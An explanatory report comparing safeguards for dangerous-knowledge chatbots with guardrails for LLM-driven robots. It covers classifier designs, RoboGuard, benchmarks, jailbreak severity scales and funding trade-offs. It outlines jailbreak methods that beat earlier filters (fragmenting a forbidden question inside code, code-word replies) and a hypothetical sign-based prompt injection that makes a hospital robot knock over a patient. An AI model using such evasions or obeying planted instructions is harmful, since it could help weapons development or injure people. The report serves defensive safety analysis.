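Severity thresholds and practicality both explain much of the division. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can put safeguards around it. According to Anthropic (2026), its October 2024 plan had four layers: access controls, filters that work during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company can apply all four without knowing anything about the user's surroundings, and it can fix a filter for all users at once.

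The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that robot makers have strong reasons to run the model on the robot itself, because a slow or broken connection to a distant server could leave the robot unable to react. When they do, the company that trained the model loses much of its ability to watch for attacks or block a user. The manufacturer is better placed to limit the harm because it knows what the robot can lift, where its cameras point and how to stop it.

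Another argument for leaving robot safety to manufacturers is economic, because people hurt by a robot can sue the company that made it. Victims of a deliberate epidemic probably couldn't prove which AI model had helped the attacker, and no company could compensate them all. The threat of lawsuits therefore protects less well against catastrophic misuse of information, so charities and governments have more reason to step in there.

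These are good reasons for separating most of the work, but they assume that somebody on the robot side will deal with deliberate misuse. A hospital delivery robot might use a model from one company, a body from another, and software from a third to connect them. A visitor could put up a sign with a hidden instruction that makes the robot knock over a patient. The visitor can be held criminally responsible if the police can identify them. The model company can say it never tested its model in that robot, the manufacturer can say the motors and brakes worked as designed, and the hospital can say it followed the operating instructions.

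Europe's machinery rules will place the main duty on the manufacturer, or on a company that substantially modifies the robot. In the United States, a court would have to assign responsibility after an incident. No federal rule appears to require any of the companies to try to jailbreak the complete robot before it is used in the hospital.

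## What does extra work buy on each side?

The largest gains from information-hazard safeguards have probably already come. Filters on leading models stop most known jailbreaks and cost little to run. Robot guardrails are much less mature and have more room for improvement, but improving them prevents little harm as long as few robots can do much damage.

### How constitutional classifiers screen a conversation

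Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI models that screen the conversation between a user and the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many example questions and answers of both the allowed and blocked kinds, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier checks the user's question, and the output classifier checks the reply while the main model is still writing it and can cut it off.

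Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard on human attackers. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one without success. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built a lighter version. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing power.

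The 3,000 hours of testing and the 4.4% come from different systems. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The filters held for five days, and then one team found a universal jailbreak. The test favored the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the advice in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the test instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

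### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the 2025 design. They could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long block of code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question.

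Jailbreaks often make the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Because the loss varied so much, Anthropic expected attackers to find jailbreaks that reduced performance less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team put a cheap screen in front of it. The final version of this screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing:

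probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of the model's internal activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe's score is high, which happens for only about 5.5% of traffic, a stronger classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
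|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

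The drop in cost is much better established than the gain in security. The figure of 5.1 is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system had been no better than the old one, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

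### What the 2026 models use

Anthropic went back to refusing many questions with its stronger models. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmless and dangerous research can look alike. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom. A blocked question goes to a weaker Claude model, so the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

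Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the launch safeguards across all topics triggered in under 5% of sessions. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the filter, Anthropic cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

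The newest models keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Most of the known failures since then were not clear breaches of the biology filters. In June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources (Kovacs, SecurityWeek). Another jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The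 dispute seems to have been about cybersecurity, since most of what Anthropic published when it brought the model back was about that.

A more worrying failure involved no jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from the filters' launch in May 2025 until April 2026. Even a very good classifier can't block anything in conversations it doesn't screen, so checking that the filters run everywhere may now be worth more than making them slightly more accurate.

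### How RoboGuard checks a robot's plan

RoboGuard, the defence that followed the RoboPAIR attacks, sits between a language-model planner and the robot. According to *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the owner first gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and some general rules. The researchers' three rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

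While the robot works, it keeps a map of the places and objects it has found. A second language model reads the map and works out what each rule means there. This model never sees the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it round. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If the map contains a person and a doorway, it might write:

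G ¬goto(person)

G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The robot must never drive to the person, and if it goes to the doorway, it must leave again. A program that uses no language model then translates the planner's proposal into the same logic and checks it against these constraints. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the constraints.

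In one test, a jailbroken robot had orders to find a person and hit them. At first nobody was on the map, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot spotted someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the next step.

In simulation, RoboPAIR got the unguarded planner to produce unsafe plans 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, the robot would have carried out unsafe plans only 2.3% of the time. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's map and constraints raised this to 5.2%. On a real Jackal, the wheeled robot from the 2024 experiments, RoboGuard cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to zero in 35 attempts, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 8%. The robot still completed every safe task.

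RoboGuard bases its constraints on the robot's map, so they will be wrong if the robot fails to detect a person or an attacker fools the camera. It also needs a plan to check, which a vision-language-action model may not produce.

### Guardrails on the same test

RoboGuard looks much weaker in an outside comparison. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, using 300 harmful instructions disguised by five kinds of jailbreak and 300 safe ones. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of the harmful instructions led to the intended harm in the simulator. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.9%, but tasks took 2.8 times as long.

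The household setting probably explains much of the difference. RoboGuard's inventors tested it on a robot that mostly drives around and inspects things, where rules about where the robot can go prevent many dangers. In a kitchen, harm often comes from what the robot does with an object, such as heating the wrong thing. RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than interventions in the other 18% could explain. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the figure with caution.

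The benchmark also shows how easily a guardrail can buy safety by making the robot useless:

| Guardrail | Harmful instructions that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | n/a | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

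RoboSafe has the best record against harm, but it intervened in about 93% of the harmful cases and 91% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama Guard, a classifier designed to moderate conversations, got the best overall score when it checked only the instruction's text before the robot started planning. It cut harm to 20.1%, blocked 2.7% of safe instructions, and added almost no delay. The overall score weights five measures equally, so a hospital that cared mainly about injuries might choose differently.

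None of these results is close to what constitutional classifiers achieve, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current planner might refuse more of the instructions before any guardrail had to act.

### What ordinary engineering already limits

Some safeguards make a robot less dangerous even if it doesn't recognise a jailbreak. Limits on motor speed and force cap how hard a malicious instruction can make it hit. Halving the top speed cuts the energy of a collision by three-quarters. Restricted zones keep a robot out of a stairwell or away from a hospital bed, and an emergency stop lets a bystander end an attack. All of these have to be outside the language model's control, unlike the obstacle avoidance that researchers got the Go2 to switch off.

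*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "action safety" and describes it as relatively well understood. Action safety doesn't cover harms where the movement is normal, such as secret filming or taking away a crutch. A force limit is the same whether the person taking a knife from the robot is a cook or a small child.

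Some of these harms are preventable if someone foresees them. A building manager can mark the space in front of a fire exit as a no-stopping zone, and a manufacturer can fit a camera shutter that closes in bathrooms. But a household robot that can handle thousands of objects can cause harm in far more ways than anyone will list.

Kim and colleagues want separate safeguards for separate kinds of failure. A "decision gate" would reject plans that make no sense in context, and an "action gate" would stop any movement that broke a physical limit, even if the plan had passed the decision gate. Other monitors would check whether the robot was behaving as the people around it wanted and expected. They argue against relying on a single trained model for all these checks, partly because real-world data contain few catastrophic failures to learn from.

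The RoboSafe result somewhat supports this view, since a guardrail that tried to judge every small movement blocked nearly everything. But Wang and colleagues tested the guardrails one at a time. Combining them might catch more attacks, or the delays and false alarms might add up.

### Are returns diminishing?

The value of a better safeguard depends on how much harm is at stake as well as on how often the safeguard fails:

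harm prevented = harm without the safeguard × reduction in its failure rate

In Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate by 81.6 percentage points, leaving it at 4.4%. If the danger had stayed the same, eliminating the rest would have been worth about one-eighteenth as much as that reduction. There is even less room to reduce the computing overhead, since the later system adds only about 1%.

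But the danger has grown. Anthropic now believes that without safeguards, Fable 5 could give someone who wanted to make a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else. If the harm at stake grows twentyfold, the last 4.4 points are worth more than the first 81.6 were. Stronger models also brought back the problem of refusing legitimate users. More accurate filters would also let biologists use the best models without applying for special access.

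Finding weaknesses has also become cheaper, now that Anthropic's automated attacker can match its human bounty hunters. This weakens the case for spending more on bounty hunters. The automated attacker doesn't replace the expert attackers, who found weaknesses that the bounty hunters had missed.

On the robot side, a conversation filter not designed for robots more than halved the harm in the benchmark, and its 20.1% failure rate leaves much room for improvement. Small teams can also make a difference. The RoboGuard paper has five authors, compared with 29 for the paper on Anthropic's second-generation classifiers. Author counts are a crude measure of effort, and many of the 29 were building a system for millions of users, but an extra researcher would probably still lower the failure rate more in robotics.

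Removing more failures does not necessarily prevent more harm. Suppose researchers could remove every remaining failure on both sides, 20.1 percentage points for robots and 4.4 for dangerous knowledge. The robot work would prevent more harm only if the total harm at stake from dangerous knowledge was less than about 4.6 times the total from robots. The two percentages come from very different tests, so this is only an illustration, but a fairly modest difference in stakes would cancel out the advantage of working in a neglected field.

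The benefit of extra work also depends on adoption. Anthropic can deploy a better classifier for all its customers within weeks, but a university team with a better robot guardrail has to persuade manufacturers to install it, and the guardrail protects nobody until they do. Early robot research may help mostly later, by giving manufacturers and regulators something to adopt when robots become common.

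### When attackers can download another model

A developer's filter protects only the models that the developer runs. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. The benefit of a filter on a closed model then depends on how much better that model is than the best unguarded alternative:

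attacks prevented = attempts × share blocked × (chance of success with the closed model − chance with the best alternative)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success with only the internet, 2% with an open model and 3% with the best closed model. A perfect filter on the closed model would cut the chance from 3% to 1% if no open model existed, but only to 2% if the attacker could switch to an open one. If the open model became as useful to the attacker as the closed one, the filter would not reduce the chance at all.

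Anthropic uses a version of this reasoning in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The comparison with biology is limited because software companies can patch a flaw once it is widely known, while a pathogen doesn't become less deadly when more people can make it. A biology filter is useless once open models provide the information it blocks, but the pathogen is still just as dangerous.

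Filters on closed models may delay misuse more than they permanently prevent it. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a filter delays attackers' access to each new level of help by about that long, and governments and DNA suppliers can use the time to prepare. Attackers can shorten the delay through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers, often collected through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* warns that others can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and describes how the company has blocked one common technique.

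People still misuse closed models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including biology. All but one of these operations involved its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos. Some attackers evidently don't bother to switch to an open model or don't know how, so filters still have some value even when open models are available.

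As open models improve, the next dollar for biosecurity probably does more good outside information-hazard safeguards, for instance in screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works regardless of which model the attacker used. A strong case for preventing biological attacks is therefore not necessarily an equally strong case for these safeguards. Someone who cares most about pandemics could reasonably give the next grant to something other than safeguards or robot jailbreak research.

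### What each side can borrow

Llama Guard's success on the robot benchmark is the clearest case of a chatbot safeguard that transfers to robots. But when Wang and colleagues gave it the robot's camera image along with the instruction, it missed 54.5% of attacks instead of 40.0%. They suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a harmful request look harmless. Current filters don't use visual context well, even though robot safety is supposed to depend on it.

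Refusal training transfers only partly to robot planners. In the RoboGuard experiments, the unguarded planner refused 98.75% of openly harmful requests, but a fixed jailbreak template got past it 82.3% of the time.

Screening that takes little compute looks more promising. Three of the six robot guardrails more than doubled the time a task took, which may be too slow around people. Anthropic solved a similar problem by using a probe to select which conversations needed a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe reads a model's internal activations, so a robot maker could try this if it had access to the planner's activations, but it wouldn't have that access if it rented the planner from another company.

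The two sides differ on whether a safeguard should see what the user said. Anthropic's classifiers improved when they read the question and the answer together, because attackers had written exchanges whose meaning was clear only from both. RoboGuard hides the user's words from the model that writes the constraints, because the words might corrupt it. Both choices make sense, because a chatbot's reply in code may be unintelligible without the question, whereas RoboGuard can check where a robot is going without knowing why.

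RoboGuard's approach could also help prevent the misuse of dangerous knowledge once AI models operate laboratory equipment, which Anthropic has begun to make possible. A text filter might miss a harmful experiment described in innocent terms, but a separate program could still check each planned step against a list of forbidden materials and procedures.

Robot researchers mostly report only how often an attack succeeds, but they could also use Anthropic's severity scale. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. Making a robot dog block a doorway would score close to zero on a scale like this if the attacker could just as easily block it in person. A printed sign that took over every delivery robot in a hospital would score much higher.

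## How can frequent small harms be weighed against rare large ones?

The usual method is to estimate the expected harm from each problem (the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is), then ask how much of that harm a programme would prevent. For two programmes that cost the same:

value of a programme = expected harm per year × share of that harm it prevents

By this measure, work on a smaller problem can do more good if it prevents a bigger share of that problem's harm. But several of the inputs are guesses, and a plausible change to one of them can reverse the answer.

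### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 robots are in use, with one serious jailbreak attack a year for every 10,000 robots. That makes 10 attacks a year. If each attack kills 0.1 people on average, robot jailbreaks kill one person a year. A programme that prevents 20% of these deaths saves 0.2 lives a year.

Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone uses a model's answers to carry out an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, ten times the toll from robots. But the leading models already have good filters, so another programme that costs the same as the robot programme prevents only 1% of the remaining harm. It saves 0.1 lives a year on average, half as many as the robot programme.

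The two programmes are equally good when the yearly chance of the weapons attack is:

break-even chance = (robot deaths per year × share prevented) ÷ (deaths in a weapons attack × share prevented)

= (1 × 20%) ÷ (1,000,000 × 1%) = 1 in 50,000

Above the break-even chance, the information programme saves more lives. With ten times as many robots and the same attack rate, that chance rises to 1 in 5,000.

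Published estimates are far higher than this. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that AI might add as much as 1.2 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, a programme that prevented 1% of the added deaths would save 12 lives a year on average, 60 times as many as the robot programme.

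### Which numbers can anyone measure?

| Input | Invented value | How well people can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 100,000 | Well, from sales figures |
| Attacks per robot-year | 1 in 10,000 | A guess now, measurable once robots are common |
| Deaths per robot attack | 0.1 | Roughly, from accidents with similar machines |
| Share of robot harm prevented | 20% | Partly, from tests of guardrails |
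| Yearly chance of a weapons attack | 1 in 100,000 | A guess |
| Deaths in a weapons attack | 1 million | A guess |
| Share of weapons harm prevented | 1% | Partly, from tests of filters |

The robot estimates should improve as incident records build up, but there is no such record for weapons attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how the first one might happen, but nobody can calculate a yearly rate from an event that is still hypothetical.

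The formula needs the share of attackers who get past a model's safeguards, but tests of filters measure how often a single jailbreak attempt does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 1.4% for requests for help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the share of attackers who succeed could be much higher than 1.4%.

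Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four of them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. As with open models, better filters on the best-protected models prevent little harm if an attacker can do nearly as well with a less protected one. Raising the less protected models to the same standard could prevent much more. The term "information-hazard safeguards" therefore covers programmes with very different values for the last row of the table.

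The example also counts only deaths. If ten serious injuries counted as much as one death, and all nine or so non-fatal robot attacks caused a serious injury, the yearly harm from robots would nearly double, from 1 death to the equivalent of 1.9. The uncertainty about a weapons attack is much larger than that increase.

### When estimates differ a thousandfold

Suppose a funder thinks three estimates of the yearly chance of a weapons attack are equally likely to be right: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. It is tempting to pick the middle one, but expected harm depends on the average:

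(1/1,000 + 1/100,000 + 1/10,000,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 1 in 3,000

At that chance, the information programme saves about 3.4 lives a year, 17 times as many as the robot programme. Nearly all of those 3.4 lives come from the highest estimate. A funder who gave that estimate only a 2% probability of being right, and otherwise assumed no risk, would arrive at exactly the break-even chance of 1 in 50,000.

This is probably the best argument for putting information hazards first, because it doesn't require confidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it gives whoever supplies the most alarming estimate a lot of influence over the decision. Someone can always propose a higher estimate, so the funder has to ask what evidence supports it. The same reasoning applies to robots, where even a small chance of many machines failing together would raise the average harm.

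Better evidence may be worth more than either programme. If a study ruled out the estimate of 1 in 1,000, the average of the other two would be about 1 in 200,000, and the robot programme would rank higher again. Larger laboratory trials with novices wouldn't give so clear an answer, but they could change the estimates considerably.

### Does a catastrophe deserve extra weight?

Under the formula, a million deaths in one attack are a million times as bad as one death. Many people think a catastrophe is worse than that. If there are ten small robot attacks a year, society can learn from each one, and manufacturers can fix the weakness before the next. A deadly epidemic might do most of its damage before anyone could respond, and it could also cause wars or economic collapse.

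Some safety rules already reflect this view. Dutch guidelines for sites such as chemical plants allow an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in 10 million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare, which in effect gives each death in the larger accident ten times the weight. In the worked example, a weight of just over two would put the information programme ahead.

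There are reasons to be careful about giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters. A death caused by a robot is as great a loss as a death in an epidemic, and the victim's family may not see why it should count for less. If a funder is concerned that a large disaster could lead to war or economic collapse, it can add those harms to its estimate, where other people can challenge them. Giving the disaster extra weight as well would count those harms twice.

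Extra weight is easiest to justify for a disaster from which humanity would never recover, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. An attack that killed a million people would be horrific, but society recovered from Covid-19, which killed several times as many. A very large weight therefore makes sense mainly for pathogens that could kill a large share of humanity, and forecasters consider those much less likely.

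### Should a tiny probability decide everything?

When choices are compared by expected value, any sacrifice can look worthwhile if the possible gain is large enough. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who asks for the victim's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, no matter how unlikely the victim thinks this is.

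In philosophy, fanaticism means preferring a big enough prize to a certain modest benefit, however unlikely the prize is. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor who can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to a speculative research project with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong but defends it, partly because people judge small probabilities badly. For example, studies have found that jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

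Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse. Putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter avoids fanaticism, but it makes the importance of saving a life depend on how close the world already is to that limit. A donor might then have to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard the problem is to escape. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10^21. Anyone who wants to refuse the final ticket must either refuse some swap along the way, however many years it adds, or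 deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

The puzzle also arises for losses, which is the form that matters for safety. It seems worth accepting a slightly higher chance of a disaster if the disaster will kill only a tenth as many people. Repeating that trade enough times turns a minute chance of a gigantic disaster into the certainty of a small one. Beckstead and Thomas think the case for such trades is, if anything, stronger for losses than for gains, because additional suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there is already a lot of it.

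Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that people can reasonably ignore tiny probabilities, and is most attracted to a rule that ignores tiny chances of *making a difference* rather than unlikely outcomes. Suppose a wonderful future has a 1% chance of happening anyway, and a research project would raise that chance by one in a billion billion. The future is not especially unlikely, but the rule would ignore the project's effect on it because the project will almost certainly make no difference.

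In the worked example, the chance of a weapons attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, but the chance that the programme prevents one is 1 in 10 million. Whether a funder may ignore these chances depends on where the threshold is set. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old dies on a given day, and both chances fall below that. But over 20 years the chance of an attack is about 1 in 5,000, which is above the threshold, so whether the risk of an attack counts as negligible depends on the period chosen.

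A threshold can also lead people to ignore the robot problem. In the example, each robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, the same as the chance of the weapons attack. A manufacturer that applied Buffon's threshold to one robot at a time would ignore a danger that kills someone every year. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues more generally that some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which people should ignore, so anyone who uses a threshold needs a way to recognise such cases.

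Tarsney (2026) holds in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, though not the most extreme attitudes on either side. If he is right, two funders could agree on every estimate and still reasonably choose different programmes.

The objection has limited force here because the philosophers' examples involve far smaller probabilities. It is reasonable to distrust an argument that relies on one chance in a billion billion, but that is no reason to dismiss a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips, although the chance of dying on one is well below one in a million. The objection hardly matters to anyone who accepts estimates near 1% a year.

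### Scoring a single jailbreak

Expected harm is a way to compare whole problems, but companies also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and outside researchers often disagree with them about this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

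Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from summer 2026, is an attempt at a common standard. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on it. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. A jailbreak that adds no capability beyond existing tools is automatically rated 0.

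Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, not for robots or weapons knowledge, but applying it to both is a useful test of what it measures. Imagine a printed code that makes one model of delivery robot drive into the nearest person, with instructions already online. Then imagine a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from a leading model. Specialists needed months to find it and reported it privately. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the scores might look like this:

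| Axis | What it measures | Robot jailbreak | Weapons jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond existing tools | 1: works after the attacker has left | 3: far more help than a search engine |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | 0: one act, one robot model | 4: most questions in the field |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to use | 4: print the code and put it up | 2: takes some skill with prompts |
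| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get it | 4: already public | 0: known only to trusted people |
| Total | | 9 | 9 |

These scores are illustrative, and another assessor might well choose different ones. Still, it is odd that a jailbreak that might break someone's leg can score the same as one that might contribute to an epidemic. None of the four axes measures the number of victims. The consequences of misuse affect the scores mainly through the top score for capability gain, which requires them to be severe.

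The scale also fits biology badly because "ease of weaponization" refers to skill with language models, so needing months of laboratory work after the jailbreak would not lower the score. Capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. But much of the concern about biological weapons is that a model could help novices do what only experts can do now.

Comparing a jailbroken robot with existing tools could lead an assessor to miss real harm. A violent partner who gets a household robot to take away someone's crutch could have taken it by hand, so the assessor might conclude that the jailbreak adds no capability and end the assessment there.

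Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when a weakness will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it. They could raise the level for a robot jailbreak if fixing it requires a technician to visit every machine. They would have to leave a weapons jailbreak at its calculated level even if that was too high given how hard the remaining steps are.

A severity score also leaves out how likely anyone is to use the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in three systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Jailbreak scoring has so far concentrated on severity. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that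 the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Scores like these can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a funder can't use them to divide a budget between work on robot jailbreaks and work on biological weapons.

### Three ways to divide a budget

Suppose a funder has $5 million, and the two programmes in the worked example cost $1 million each. Robot safety has few trained researchers, so each further million spent there saves half as many lives as the one before. Work on information hazards is already large enough that each further million saves only 10% fewer lives than the one before. The table shows the lives saved per year for two possible chances of a weapons attack.

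| Robots / information | Yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 | Yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5m / $0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| $2m / $3m | 0.57 | 27.4 |
| $1m / $4m | 0.54 | 34.6 |
| $0 / $5m | 0.41 | 41.0 |

One rule is to **put everything into the programme with the highest expected value**. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, the robot programme has the higher expected value in the first comparison, but giving it the whole $5 million is the worst choice in that column. The rule works only if the funder applies it to each million in turn, which leads to the $2 million and $3 million split. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, all the money goes to information hazards under this rule. The rule makes the best use of the estimates but offers no protection if they are wrong.

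**Guaranteeing each problem a fixed minimum** keeps some experts in both fields, and experts are hard to replace quickly. But compared with spending everything on information hazards, a $1 million minimum for robots would save 0.13 more lives a year if the lower chance is right and 6.4 fewer if the higher one is. It is worthwhile only if the funder puts the probability of the higher chance below about 2%. It is also unclear what counts as a problem. If robot jailbreaks deserve a guaranteed share, so might self-driving cars, drones and hacked medical devices, and the budget would soon run out.

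The funder could reserve $100,000 a year to track the risk from robots by recording incidents and repeating jailbreak tests, and move more money to robot safety if the danger grew. Suppose the yearly chance of a weapons attack is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 10% chance that robot attacks have become ten times as common without anyone noticing. Finding out would let the funder move the whole budget to robot safety and save about 0.6 more lives a year, so the reserve would save about 0.06 lives a year on average. Taking the $100,000 from information-hazard safeguards would lose about 0.008 lives a year.

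The reserve looks much worse if the chance of a weapons attack is 1 in 1,000. It then leads to the loss of about 0.7 lives a year, though that is still only about a tenth of the loss under the fixed minimum. Robot harm would also have to grow more than thirtyfold before the findings changed the budget.

Tracking incidents works better for robot attacks than for weapons knowledge because small robot attacks are likely to come before large ones, giving the funder time to react. A biological attack might come with no smaller ones before it, so a funder who waited for incidents before paying for safeguards could easily be too late.

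## Which robot capabilities would change the ranking?

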